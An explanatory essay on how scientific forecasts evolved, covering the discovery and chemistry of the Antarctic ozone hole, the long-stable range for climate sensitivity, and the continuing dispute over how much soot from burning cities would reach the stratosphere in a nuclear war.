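In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. In the 1960s, the ozone overhead in October had been around 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. In 1983 it fell below 200 units for the first time. The losses appeared each spring and had grown as CFCs accumulated in the air, and Farman's team suggested that chlorine was the cause.

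None of the models had predicted the ozone hole. They dealt almost entirely with reactions between gases and left out the ones that happen on the surfaces of cloud particles. During the polar winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. *Time-varying trends from Arctic ozonesonde time series in the years 1994–2022* describes how hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate then react on the cloud particles and release their chlorine, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring. The models had treated these two compounds as fairly safe stores for chlorine, and adding chlorine nitrate had helped to lower the forecasts in 1976.

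A second piece of chemistry was missing. The original cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere, especially under weak polar sunlight. In the hole, two molecules of chlorine monoxide can combine instead. Sunlight then splits the pair and frees both chlorine atoms to destroy more ozone. This cycle needs a lot of chlorine monoxide, which the cloud reactions supply.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, NASA's software flagged any value below 180 units as doubtful, because nobody had calibrated the instrument for ozone that low. The software did not throw these readings away, although people often give that as the reason NASA missed the hole. When NASA's team began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, it noticed a large increase in flagged values. The team suspected the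 instrument, so it compared the values with the only Antarctic ground readings it could easily get, from the South Pole. Those readings were about 300 units, which made the satellite look wrong. But the people at the Pole had read the wrong channels on their instrument, a mistake they did not report until 1986.

By December 1984 NASA's team trusted its data enough to submit an abstract to a conference planned for the following August, but the British paper came out first. Farman was more critical of NASA in an oral history interview, saying that some 70% of the October data was being flagged and that nobody was looking at it. The abstract is evidence against his second claim, though NASA was certainly slow. Japanese researchers had also recorded low ozone at their Syowa station in 1982. When Shigeru Chubachi presented those readings in Greece in 1984, other scientists told him to check his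 instrument, according to a comment by Martin Heimann on Gavin's article.

Checking the instrument first was sensible, since faulty instruments are far more common than large unexplained changes in the atmosphere. But several groups were each checking their own instruments without the others' data. The British and satellite readings together were much stronger evidence than either alone, because a fault in a satellite would not affect the ground instrument at Halley.

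### Three explanations and one test

The measurements showed that ozone was disappearing, but not why. Some meteorologists thought the circulation over Antarctica had changed, so that ozone-poor air from below was rising into the stratosphere. Others blamed the sun, whose activity had peaked around 1980 and might have produced extra nitrogen oxides, as the protons had in 1972. The third explanation was chlorine, and in 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that polar clouds were activating it.

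Farman thought he had already ruled out the first explanation, because winds and temperatures above Halley had not shifted while the ozone fell. Many meteorologists disagreed. More measurements of ozone alone would not have helped much, since all three explanations predicted low ozone. They did, however, predict different amounts of other gases:

| Explanation | What the air in the hole should contain | What the flights found |
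|---|---|---|
| Rising air | More nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground | Less nitrous oxide |
| Solar activity | More nitrogen oxides such as nitric oxide | Very little of them |
| Chlorine | Much more chlorine monoxide | Over a hundred times the usual amount |

NASA led the test in August and September 1987, using two aircraft based at Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One was an ER-2, a converted spy plane that could fly into the hole at about 18 km. In late August its instruments measured high chlorine monoxide inside the polar winds, but ozone had not yet fallen much there. By mid-September it had dropped steeply. As the plane flew south across the edge of the hole, chlorine monoxide rose sharply and ozone fell. Even in small patches near the edge, ozone was lower where chlorine monoxide was higher.

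Chlorine monoxide was high before most of the ozone disappeared, which makes it unlikely that some other difference between the two bodies of air separated by the polar winds caused both the rise in chlorine monoxide and the fall in ozone. At the reaction rates measured in laboratories, there was also enough chlorine monoxide to account for most of the loss. Gavin calls the campaign's results definitive.

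The meteorologists were right that air movement mattered, since without the isolated, very cold air there would be no clouds to activate the chlorine. But it was the amount of chlorine that had changed since the 1960s. Specialists reached this answer less than three years after the British paper, whereas ten years of work on reaction rates had not settled the size of the global loss. They were able to answer sooner partly because the hole was enormous, returned every year and could be entered by aircraft.

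### Does "negative learning" describe what happened?

*Negative learning* is a period in which new research moves expert opinion away from the right answer. It can happen even with good data and correct reasoning, if nobody is considering the right answer.

Suppose that chemists consider two models equally likely, one predicting a large loss of ozone and the other a small loss. They then measure chlorine monoxide over Texas and get a result 20 times more probable under the second model, so their confidence in a small loss rises from 50% to about 95%. Now add a third model, which makes the same prediction as the second for Texas but also predicts severe losses wherever polar clouds form. If the chemists had started with all three models equally likely, the measurement would have left the second and third at about 49% each. The evidence against the first model is equally strong in both cases,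 but chemists who have not thought of the third model will assign its share of the probability to the second.

In calculations for the 1985 assessment, Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass ran a model 329 times, varying the reaction rates at random within their known uncertainties. The average eventual ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.5 points. When they kept only the 125 runs that matched measurements of nitrogen oxides and chlorine monoxide at 25 km, the average fell to 3.0% and the standard deviation to 2.2 points. Selecting runs that fit the data made the forecast lower and more precise, but every run lacked the cloud reactions.

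Johnston and colleagues understood the problem in general terms. They wrote that a computer can explore errors in measured rates, but not reactions missing because "no one has thought of them yet". Even so, they hoped that the "omission of critical steps is now less likely".

*Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), by the chemist Paul Crutzen and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, argues from the ozone case that scientific learning can mislead policy makers, particularly when scientists have few observations and only simple models of a complex system. By 1984 many people had stopped worrying about CFCs, though the United States had already banned them in most spray cans.

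One objection to calling this negative learning is that the hole did not contradict the forecasts. The Academy had estimated the global average loss far in the future. A 45% loss for two months a year over the 5% of the Earth's surface nearest the South Pole lowers the yearly global average by about 0.4%, so a forecast of 2–4% could have been correct even though the hole formed. No one will ever know what the eventual loss would have been, because governments phased out CFCs.

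But the models also failed outside Antarctica. Solomon (1999) reports that total ozone fell markedly over many regions after about 1980. At 60° north, the latitude of Oslo, satellites recorded a late-winter loss of 6–8% over the 1980s. Models that included only reactions between gases calculated a loss of 1–2%. Adding reactions on droplets of sulphuric acid raised this to 3–4%, and adding polar clouds as well raised it to 5–7%. The gas-only models had therefore also underestimated the danger to populated regions, and the label fits that failure better than it fits the missed hole.

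The higher forecast of 1979, however, depended on a figure for chlorine monoxide in the lower stratosphere that was far too high, and later measurements corrected this mistake. If 16.5% was nearer the truth than 2–4%, that was partly because an error that exaggerated the loss had offset an omission that made the forecast too low. The overall forecast probably got worse even as chemists came to understand individual reactions better.

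Comparing the Academy's 1976 range of 2–20% with its 1984 range of 2–4% also exaggerates how far opinion had narrowed, because the earlier range allowed for many kinds of uncertainty. Cicerone warned in 1982 that the estimates might keep rising and falling. Throughout this period, research moved opinion towards the truth about the basic mechanism. By 1982 Cicerone saw no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at an altitude of about 40 km, and scientists reported losses in the upper stratosphere later that decade.

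Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) offer another explanation for forecasts that turn out too low. They argue that scientists value restraint and so tend to err "on the side of least drama". Their cases include predictions of Arctic ozone loss. The doubts about the Japanese and satellite readings fit this explanation. The Academy's figures fit it less well, because the 1979 panel more than doubled the previous estimate when the measured rates implied a greater loss. The later reductions also followed laboratory results, and the Los Angeles Times described the mostly downward direction of the revisions as coincidence.

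### Evidence of recovery

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, later allowed another test. If chlorine caused the losses, ozone should return as chlorine declines. *Persistent extreme ultraviolet irradiance in Antarctica despite the ozone recovery onset* reports that recovery has become visible in early spring, although a hole still forms every year and is often larger than Antarctica.

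The ozone hole can also be small in a particular year because of the weather, so a few years of small holes do not prove that the treaty worked. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues therefore examined the pattern of recovery across months and heights. Satellite data since 2005 matched the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine and bromine, and natural variation was very unlikely to have produced it. Full recovery will take much longer, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* reports simulations in which Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level between 2063 and 2067.

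## Why did forty years of research barely narrow the range for climate sensitivity?

The central forecast about global warming hardly changed in forty years, whereas forecasts of ozone loss moved up and down for ten. In 1979 nine scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air would warm the Earth's surface by 1.5 to 4.5°C once the oceans had caught up with the extra heat. Scientists call this warming the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range.

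### Where the 1979 range came from

The US National Academy of Sciences had asked the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead the group, which met for five days that July. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues began with simple physics. Doubling CO₂ traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the surface warms until it sends that much more back to space. If nothing else changed, this would take about 1°C of warming.

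But warming has effects that increase or reduce it, called *feedbacks*. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, which raises the figure to about 2°C. Melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which raises it to about 2.4°C. Allowing for errors in its estimates of these feedbacks, the group got a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

The group relied more, however, on five computer simulations, only one of them published. Syukuro Manabe's team in Princeton had produced three and James Hansen's team at NASA two. The results ranged from about 2°C to 3.9°C. The group thought that Manabe's models probably understated some feedbacks and that Hansen's exaggerated them. It therefore took its lower bound, 2°C, from Manabe's results and its upper bound, 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's models. It called these bounds "at best informed guesses".

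The group then subtracted only 0.5°C from the lower bound, because it had found no process that would greatly reduce the warming. It added 1°C to the upper bound because the effect of high clouds was so uncertain. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. The group did not say how likely the true value was to lie inside the range.

| Assessment | Range for equilibrium sensitivity | Best estimate |
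|---|---|---|
| Charney group, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Near 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

In each of its last three reports, the IPCC gave a range that it considered at least 66% likely to contain the true value. The lower end rose in 2007, fell back in 2013 and rose again in 2021. The upper end did not change until 2021.

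### Why very high values are hard to rule out

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, argued that the arithmetic of feedbacks was itself to blame. They used a slightly higher figure than Charney's group for the warming without feedbacks, 1.2°C, and this formula:

warming = 1.2°C / (1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of the final warming that feedbacks supply. If *f* is 0.5, feedbacks supply half of it.

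| *f* | Warming | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4°C | – |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C | 0.6°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C | 1.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C | 2.0°C |

Each equal increase in *f* adds more warming than the last. If scientists know only that *f* is 0.7, give or take 0.1, the warming could be up to 1°C lower than their best estimate or up to 2°C higher. Charney's group had run into the same effect. Its simple calculation allowed an equal error in either direction, but the resulting range ran from 0.8°C below the best estimate to 2.1°C above it.

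Better knowledge of *f* may also do little to make moderately high sensitivities less likely. Suppose the best estimate of *f* is 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and errors that follow a bell curve. The chance that the sensitivity lies between 4.5 and 8°C is then about 18%, and it stays at 18% if the standard deviation is halved to 0.1. The chance of more than 8°C falls from 16% to 2%, but much of that probability moves into the 4.5 to 8°C range. Roe and Baker therefore expected the next IPCC range to look much like the last. *Science* published a commentary on their paper under the title *Call Off the Quest* (2007).

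They were right about the next report, published in 2013, but it changed only the lower end of the range, and their argument does not explain that change. *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) replied that their conclusion did not follow even from their own assumptions. The same example supports this reply. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the values of *f* within one standard deviation of the best estimate give a warming of 2.2 to 8°C. With 0.1 the range is 2.7 to 4.8°C, and with 0.05 it is 3 to 4°C. The formula explains why the range is lopsided and why its upper end is slow to fall. But a much more precise estimate of *f*, which researchers lacked for decades, would have narrowed the range a great deal.

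### Clouds, air pollution and the oceans

Clouds were the main reason. Low clouds cool the surface by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin clouds tend to warm it by trapping heat, so their effect on warming depends on which kinds increase or decrease as temperatures rise. In the two surveys of climate models that Roe and Baker used, estimates of the cloud feedback varied roughly two to six times as much as estimates of the other main feedbacks.

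Most clouds are also too small for global models to represent one by one. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes, which were hundreds of kilometres wide in 1979, and uses rules to estimate the cloud in each box from conditions such as its average temperature and humidity. Modellers can adjust these rules until the simulated clouds resemble today's, but, as Charney's group warned, that does not guarantee that the clouds will respond correctly to more CO₂.

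From about 2000, researchers tried to avoid this problem by working out the sensitivity from the warming that had already happened. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, describe the energy budget behind the method, which one can rearrange as:

sensitivity = 4 × warming so far / (*F* − *N*)

*F* is the extra heating since pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. *N* is the Earth's *energy imbalance*, the part of that heating the planet is still absorbing, mostly into the oceans. The 4 is the heating from doubled CO₂.

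The difficulty is estimating *F*, because burning fuel also produces aerosols, tiny particles that cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. Suppose, in round numbers, that the world has warmed by 1°C, that greenhouse gases add 3 watts and that the imbalance is 0.5 watts. If aerosols cancel 0.5 watts of the heating, *F* is 2.5 and the sensitivity is 2°C. If they cancel 1.5 watts, *F* is 1.5 and the sensitivity is 4°C. Scientists cannot easily tell which is right, partly because almost nobody measured the atmosphere before industry began to pollute it.

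The oceans complicate the calculation in two ways. Charney's group warned that they could delay the warming by decades, so a small rise at first would not prove that the sensitivity was low. Measurements of *N* have since made it much easier to account for that delay. Scientists took longer to recognise the second complication, which is that the strength of the feedbacks depends on where the surface warms. Some regions have warmed much more slowly than others. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, gives the example of the Southern Ocean, which has hardly warmed yet, so the melting of its sea ice has added little to the warming so far. Scientists call the influence of this uneven warming the *pattern effect*.

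Kate Marvel and colleagues at NASA tested the method on climate models, where researchers can measure the true sensitivity directly. The models' sensitivity averaged 3.1°C. When the team estimated it from the models' simulations of recent history, they got only 2.3°C. When they made the models follow observed sea temperatures, the estimate fell to 1.8°C. The real record could therefore make an average sensitivity look low.

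This helps explain the IPCC's reversal in 2013. Estimates based on the historical record then clustered around 2°C, while models and studies of past climates gave higher values. The IPCC could not explain the mismatch, so it lowered the bottom of its range to include both. If its 2021 range is right, the change was a mild case of negative learning, as with the ozone forecasts.

### Did experts anchor on the old number?

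Scientists may also have kept the range partly because it was already established. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued this in a 1998 paper, *Anchoring devices in science for policy*. As Lahn summarises their history in *Boundary Objects*, climate sensitivity began as a way of comparing models, by doubling the CO₂ in each one and seeing how much it warmed. When modellers had to brief governments, they used the same figures to estimate how the real climate would behave. Bert Bolin, who had been in Charney's group and later chaired the IPCC, presented the range to the first United Nations climate conference in 1995. Once governments were using it, changing it without a very good reason would have been awkward.

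The table partly supports this charge. The range began as two guesses with a margin added, and by 2013 it had become an interval with a stated probability. The numbers were the same, even though the evidence had grown from a handful of simulations to dozens of studies using several methods.

Hausfather reports a different explanation from the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who thinks the 1979 range was far too narrow for what anyone knew at the time. In his view, research then reduced the real uncertainty while scientists became more honest about how much remained, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. This is plausible, because Charney's group had little evidence except models and knew nothing of the pattern effect.

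The IPCC's rules also favoured the old range. The IPCC reviews published research but may not do its own, so it had limited means of combining conflicting estimates into one. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves combined the existing estimates in 2006 and got a much narrower range than any of them gave separately. Their blog post *climate sensitivity is 3c* (2006) argues that the estimates rested on essentially independent observations, so scientists had to combine them using Bayes's rule. Other researchers worried that the estimates shared assumptions, which would make the combined range too narrow.

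Anchoring on earlier estimates, real scientific uncertainty and the IPCC's rules would each have kept the range unchanged, so we can't tell from the range itself how much each contributed. Anchoring probably mattered most before 2007. From 2007 on, the IPCC changed the range three times and could cite new evidence each time.

### What was settled in the meantime

While the range barely narrowed, scientists settled the more basic question of whether humans were warming the climate. In 1979 global warming was still mostly a forecast. According to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019), the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, and some journalists were speculating about an ice age. By 2020 the air contained about 416 parts per million of CO₂, up from 334 in 1979, and the world was around 1°C warmer than before industrialisation.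 The IPCC wrote in 1995 that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it called the human contribution to warming "unequivocal".

Whether CO₂ warms the planet was an easier question than how much, because every value in the range predicts warming. A rise of 1°C is far more probable if CO₂ traps heat than if it does not. But a sensitivity of 2°C with weak cooling from aerosols explains that rise about as well as a sensitivity of 4°C with strong cooling. The rise is therefore strong evidence that CO₂ causes warming, but it barely helps distinguish between the two sensitivities.

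The remaining disagreement also matters less for policy than the width of the range suggests. According to one study that Hausfather cites, a sensitivity close to 2°C would give governments only about ten more years to bring net emissions to zero.

### The 2020 assessment

After a 2015 workshop in Germany, Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues made the first full attempt to combine all the main evidence. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), they estimated how probable the evidence would be for each possible sensitivity, then used Bayes's rule to turn those probabilities into a range for sensitivity.

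They mainly estimated the *effective sensitivity*, because a climate can take thousands of years to reach equilibrium. To find a model's effective sensitivity, researchers suddenly quadruple its CO₂ and run it for 150 years. As the model warms, its energy imbalance shrinks. Researchers plot the imbalance against the warming, extend the line to the point where the imbalance would reach zero, and scale the warming at that point to a doubling of CO₂. The result is usually a little lower than the equilibrium sensitivity, because some feedbacks grow stronger later.

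The first line of evidence was the physics of feedbacks, which the team studied with satellite data, theory and detailed simulations. An effective sensitivity below 2°C would require clouds to reduce warming overall, and the team found this very unlikely.

The historical record was also evidence against low climate sensitivity, because the world had already warmed by 1°C without a doubling of CO₂. But it did almost nothing to rule out high values. The middle half of the estimates based on this record alone extended beyond 8°C, mainly because of uncertainty about aerosol cooling and the pattern effect.

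Past climates supplied the best evidence against high values. About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, the world was roughly 3 to 7°C colder than today, with less CO₂ in the air and more ice on land. If the climate were extremely sensitive, the world should have been even colder. The team also used evidence from a warm period about three million years ago, when temperatures were 1 to 3°C higher than now.

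| Effective sensitivity | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Central calculation | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| After robustness tests | 2.3–4.5°C | 2.0–5.7°C |

In the robustness tests, the team dropped whole lines of evidence or changed the *prior*, the probability given to each value before considering the evidence. The central 66% range for equilibrium sensitivity was slightly higher, at 2.6 to 4.1°C. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), an article by members of the team, puts the chance of a value above 4.5°C at 6–18%.

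Much of the narrowing came from combining lines of evidence that agreed. If three methods each give 3°C with a standard error of 1°C, together they give 3°C with a standard error of about 0.6°C if their errors are independent, but the standard error stays at 1°C if they all share the same error. Sherwood and colleagues judged their three lines of evidence largely independent, but they had used climate models to help interpret each one and acknowledged that a flaw in those models could affect all three.

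The team also listed what would have to be true for its range to be badly wrong. A sensitivity below 1.5°C would require an undiscovered cloud process that cools the planet strongly, almost no cooling from aerosols, and estimates for the warm period that are too high. A sensitivity above 4.5°C would require clouds to amplify warming much more than satellite data suggest, and scientists to have greatly overestimated how far ice sheets and dust cooled the ice-age world.

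Critics could reasonably object that these calculations contain a lot of judgement. Gavin (2020), a member of the team, accepted this in *Climate Sensitivity*, remarking that it was perhaps unsurprising for a group of experts to arrive at something close to what experts already thought. But unlike Charney's group, the team published its assumptions and code, so a critic can change an assumption and see how much the answer changes.

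The IPCC adopted roughly the team's range in 2021, even though the spread among climate models had recently grown. About 35% of the new generation of models had sensitivities above 4.5°C. The IPCC stopped basing its temperature projections directly on the spread among models.

### Higher or lower since 2020?

In 2022, the statistician Nic Lewis reworked the 2020 calculation and got a much lower best estimate, about 2.2°C. Sherwood and Forest replied that his estimate was lower mainly because he ruled out a large pattern effect and assumed less cooling from aerosols. Sherwood was defending his own assessment, but several newer studies by other groups also support a large pattern effect.

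*Climate Sensitivity*, from Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate science, gives a simpler reason to doubt values below 2°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.5°C, the energy imbalance has recently exceeded 1 watt per square metre, and the total heating is still below the 4 watts per square metre that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Putting these numbers into the earlier formula gives a sensitivity of at least 4 × 1.5 / (4 − 1), or 2°C. This minimum depends partly on some unusually hot recent years, and would be 1.7°C if the warming were 1.3°C.

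Sherwood and Forest concluded that studies since 2020 had not clearly narrowed the range, or moved it up or down. Several reported a narrower range, but each relied on one set of assumptions and did not account for reasonable alternatives. Even the choice between two defensible priors could shift one end of the 2020 range as much as leaving out a line of evidence.

More recent arguments have mostly been for higher values. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C. Hansen's models had supplied the upper bound in 1979. They believe aerosols have offset more warming than the IPCC estimates, which would make *F* smaller and the sensitivity higher. The ice-age evidence counts against a value that high, unless ice-age temperatures were near the cold end of the estimates.

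The energy imbalance has become part of this dispute because it has grown so quickly. Bhowmick's *Earth's energy imbalance has doubled* (2026) describes the Earth as gaining heat faster than ever before. According to *I conti della Terra non tornano più* (2026), Internazionale's Italian translation of an article from The Economist, NASA's satellites show that the planet is reflecting less sunlight and absorbing more. Models had not predicted such a fast rise.

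A larger imbalance does not necessarily mean a higher sensitivity. In the earlier example with weak aerosol cooling, *F* was 2.5, *N* was 0.5 and the sensitivity was 2°C. If *N* doubles to 1 and nothing else changes, the sensitivity rises to about 2.7°C. But if *N* rose because cleaner air let in another 0.5 watts of sunlight, *F* also rises by 0.5 and the sensitivity stays at 2°C. Sherwood and Forest had argued in 2024 that scientists already knew the imbalance quite well, so measuring it more exactly would help little until they understood aerosols and the pattern effect better.

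Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by checking which models reproduce the satellite record. A 2026 preprint by Gergana Gyuleva, Erich Fischer, Reto Knutti and Sebastian Sippel concludes that natural variation had been holding down surface warming, so estimates based on surface temperatures came out too low. Connor (2026), in *Just when you thought it couldn’t get worse*, presents this as evidence that the climate is more sensitive than scientists thought. But the passage Connor quotes is about the *transient climate response*, the warming at the moment CO₂ doubles after rising by 1% a year. That figure matters more for the next few decades, but it is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity and does not determine it. Sherwood and Forest warn against relying only on comparisons with models, because the models may all share errors in how they treat aerosols and the pattern of warming.

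## Why is nuclear winter still disputed after forty years?

Researchers have no record against which to test estimates of nuclear winter comparable to the century of warming and the last ice age that climate scientists could use to test estimates of climate sensitivity. Only two cities have burned after nuclear attacks, both in August 1945, and nobody has observed what happens to the smoke when a hundred burn at once. Researchers must therefore calculate every step from the explosions to the harvests. They disagree most about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years.

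### From the bombs to the harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking things such as gas pipes. The blast can also put out flames and bury fuel under rubble. If the fires merge, they may become a *firestorm*, in which one huge column of hot air rises from the city and pulls in wind from every side. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) gives the usual conditions for a firestorm, which come from the mass fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must burn, with half the buildings alight at once, at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, and little wind. Hiroshima had a firestorm, as did Hamburg and Dresden after conventional bombing. Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills.

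Soot from the fires absorbs sunlight. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which makes both rise further. The ground below gets less light, so it cools, and less rain falls. Crops could then fail even in countries far from the war. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon thinks the changed climate and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many people as the explosions, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of his Stanford lecture.

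### The first estimates

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set forests alight and fill the air with smoke, but they did not calculate the effect on temperature. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so a year later, and they included smoke from cities. Their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They calculated that temperatures on land would fall to −20°C about a month after the war and stay below normal for 300 days (Scouras, Ice and Proper, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, 2024).

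The model was very simple. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over the middle of a continent, with no ocean to supply heat. Critics also objected that it ignored feedbacks and poorly represented how rain removes smoke.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported milder results in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model accounted for heat from the oceans and for rain removing some of the smoke. They concluded that the cooling would be more like a sudden autumn than a winter and the most apocalyptic forecasts had become very improbable, but they still expected serious damage to farming. Most other studies of the 1980s also found less cooling than the 1983 paper, but enough to matter worldwide. In the early 1990s improved models again gave drops of 10 to 20°C on land, so the estimates did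 not steadily shrink as the models got better.

The nearest thing to a test came in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to cool South Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the area around the Persian Gulf, but most of it stayed within about 6 km of the ground and had no noticeable effect on the world's climate. In *Nuclear Winter*, Bean (2022), a blogger on naval and military history who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, puts the soot at about 8 million tonnes. That is more than the 4 to 5 million that studies expect if India and Pakistan drop a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities.

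The Kuwait oil fires showed that a large amount of soot does not necessarily rise into the stratosphere. Sagan had expected that it would, so the result counts against his judgement. But the wells were scattered across the desert and burned for months. Alan Robock, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, argues that the smoke was too spread out to heat up and rise as smoke from a burning city would. The fires are therefore weak evidence about whether firestorms lift soot into the stratosphere. People who believed this and people who doubted it could both have expected separate oil fires to lift much less, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

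### A smaller war, and a larger disagreement

Publication on nuclear winter nearly stopped from 1994 to 2006. It resumed when Toon, Turco, Robock and others studied what would happen if India and Pakistan each dropped fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, on the other's cities. They estimated that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper part of the lower atmosphere. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used a modern climate model to estimate that this soot would cool the globe by about 1.25°C and reduce rainfall by 10%, with effects lasting for years. The bombs had less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. The simulated effect was so large partly because strong subtropical sunlight heated the soot, making it rise high into the stratosphere.

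The same group also re-examined a war between the superpowers. In its model, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 7 to 8°C and cut rainfall by 45%. A different climate model gave similar results in 2019.

*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) repeated the India–Pakistan scenario with a model that included ozone chemistry. In the simulation, cooling reached 1.6°C after about five years, and populated regions lost 20–50% of their ozone. Frosts shortened the growing season in farming regions by up to 40 days.

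Then the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, simulated the same war. Its team modelled the fireball and the fire instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) found that the bombs would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the "vast majority" would never rise above about 12 km. In the simulation, rain removed most of the soot within months, and the effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years.

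The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed where Mills and colleagues had put it, and got much the same cooling. The two groups therefore agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere, but disagree about how it would get there.

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, simulated individual smoke plumes with different amounts of burned fuel. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that the climate effects depended heavily on how much fuel burned.

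| Study | Where the soot goes | Effect on the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Placed at 9–13.5 km, then most rises into the stratosphere | Cooling of up to 1.6°C, lasting more than a decade |
| Reisner and colleagues | Mostly below 9 km | Slight cooling for up to 5 years |
| Wagman and colleagues, 10 kg of fuel burned per square metre | Stays low, and rain soon removes it | No global effect |
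| Wagman and colleagues, 160 kg burned per square metre | Reaches the stratosphere | Cooling, with sunlight reduced for about 4 years |

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a "nuclear winter". The Los Alamos team wrote that none of its simulations produced one. Robock's group does not use the term for the India–Pakistan case either. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for the much colder aftermath of a war between the United States and Russia. The Los Alamos team did not simulate that war, in which the bombs would be larger and would probably hit cities containing more flammable material.

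### How much would burn?

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos paper in 2019, and the Los Alamos team replied. Hess summarises both. The critics' main objection was that Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel. The team had based its target on a suburb of Atlanta, partly because it had good data on the buildings there and partly because a weapons laboratory did not want to name a foreign city. The critics calculated that the most heavily damaged area held only 1.4 kg of fuel per square metre and the whole simulated area 9.1 kg, both far below the 40 kg needed for a firestorm. They said that every Indian and Pakistani city in their own scenario had more than ten times as much fuel as Los Alamos assumed. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

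The Los Alamos team responded with new simulations. Raising the fuel to 40 kg per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kg, near the top of the critics' estimates, multiplied it by about six. The fire ran short of oxygen, so much of the extra fuel did not burn at first. The team thought later smouldering would put little soot high in the air. It added that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, which would collapse into rubble and smother the flames. It also said it had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot.

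This was a good answer to the claim that more fuel would produce proportionally more soot, but it did not address the critics' complaint that nobody had shown the Los Alamos model could produce a firestorm at all. If the model cannot reproduce the Hamburg firestorm of 1943, its failure to produce one in Lahore is weak evidence that a real one would not form there. Simulating the Hamburg fire would be a fair test of the model.

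### How much would rise?

Suppose burning cities emit 5 million tonnes of soot. If 80% rises high enough to last, 4 million tonnes remain to block the sun, compared with 300,000 tonnes if only 6% does. The same fires would therefore leave about thirteen times as much lasting soot under one estimate as under the other. Bean uses these two percentages to compare the older studies with Los Alamos, although the percentages measure somewhat different things.

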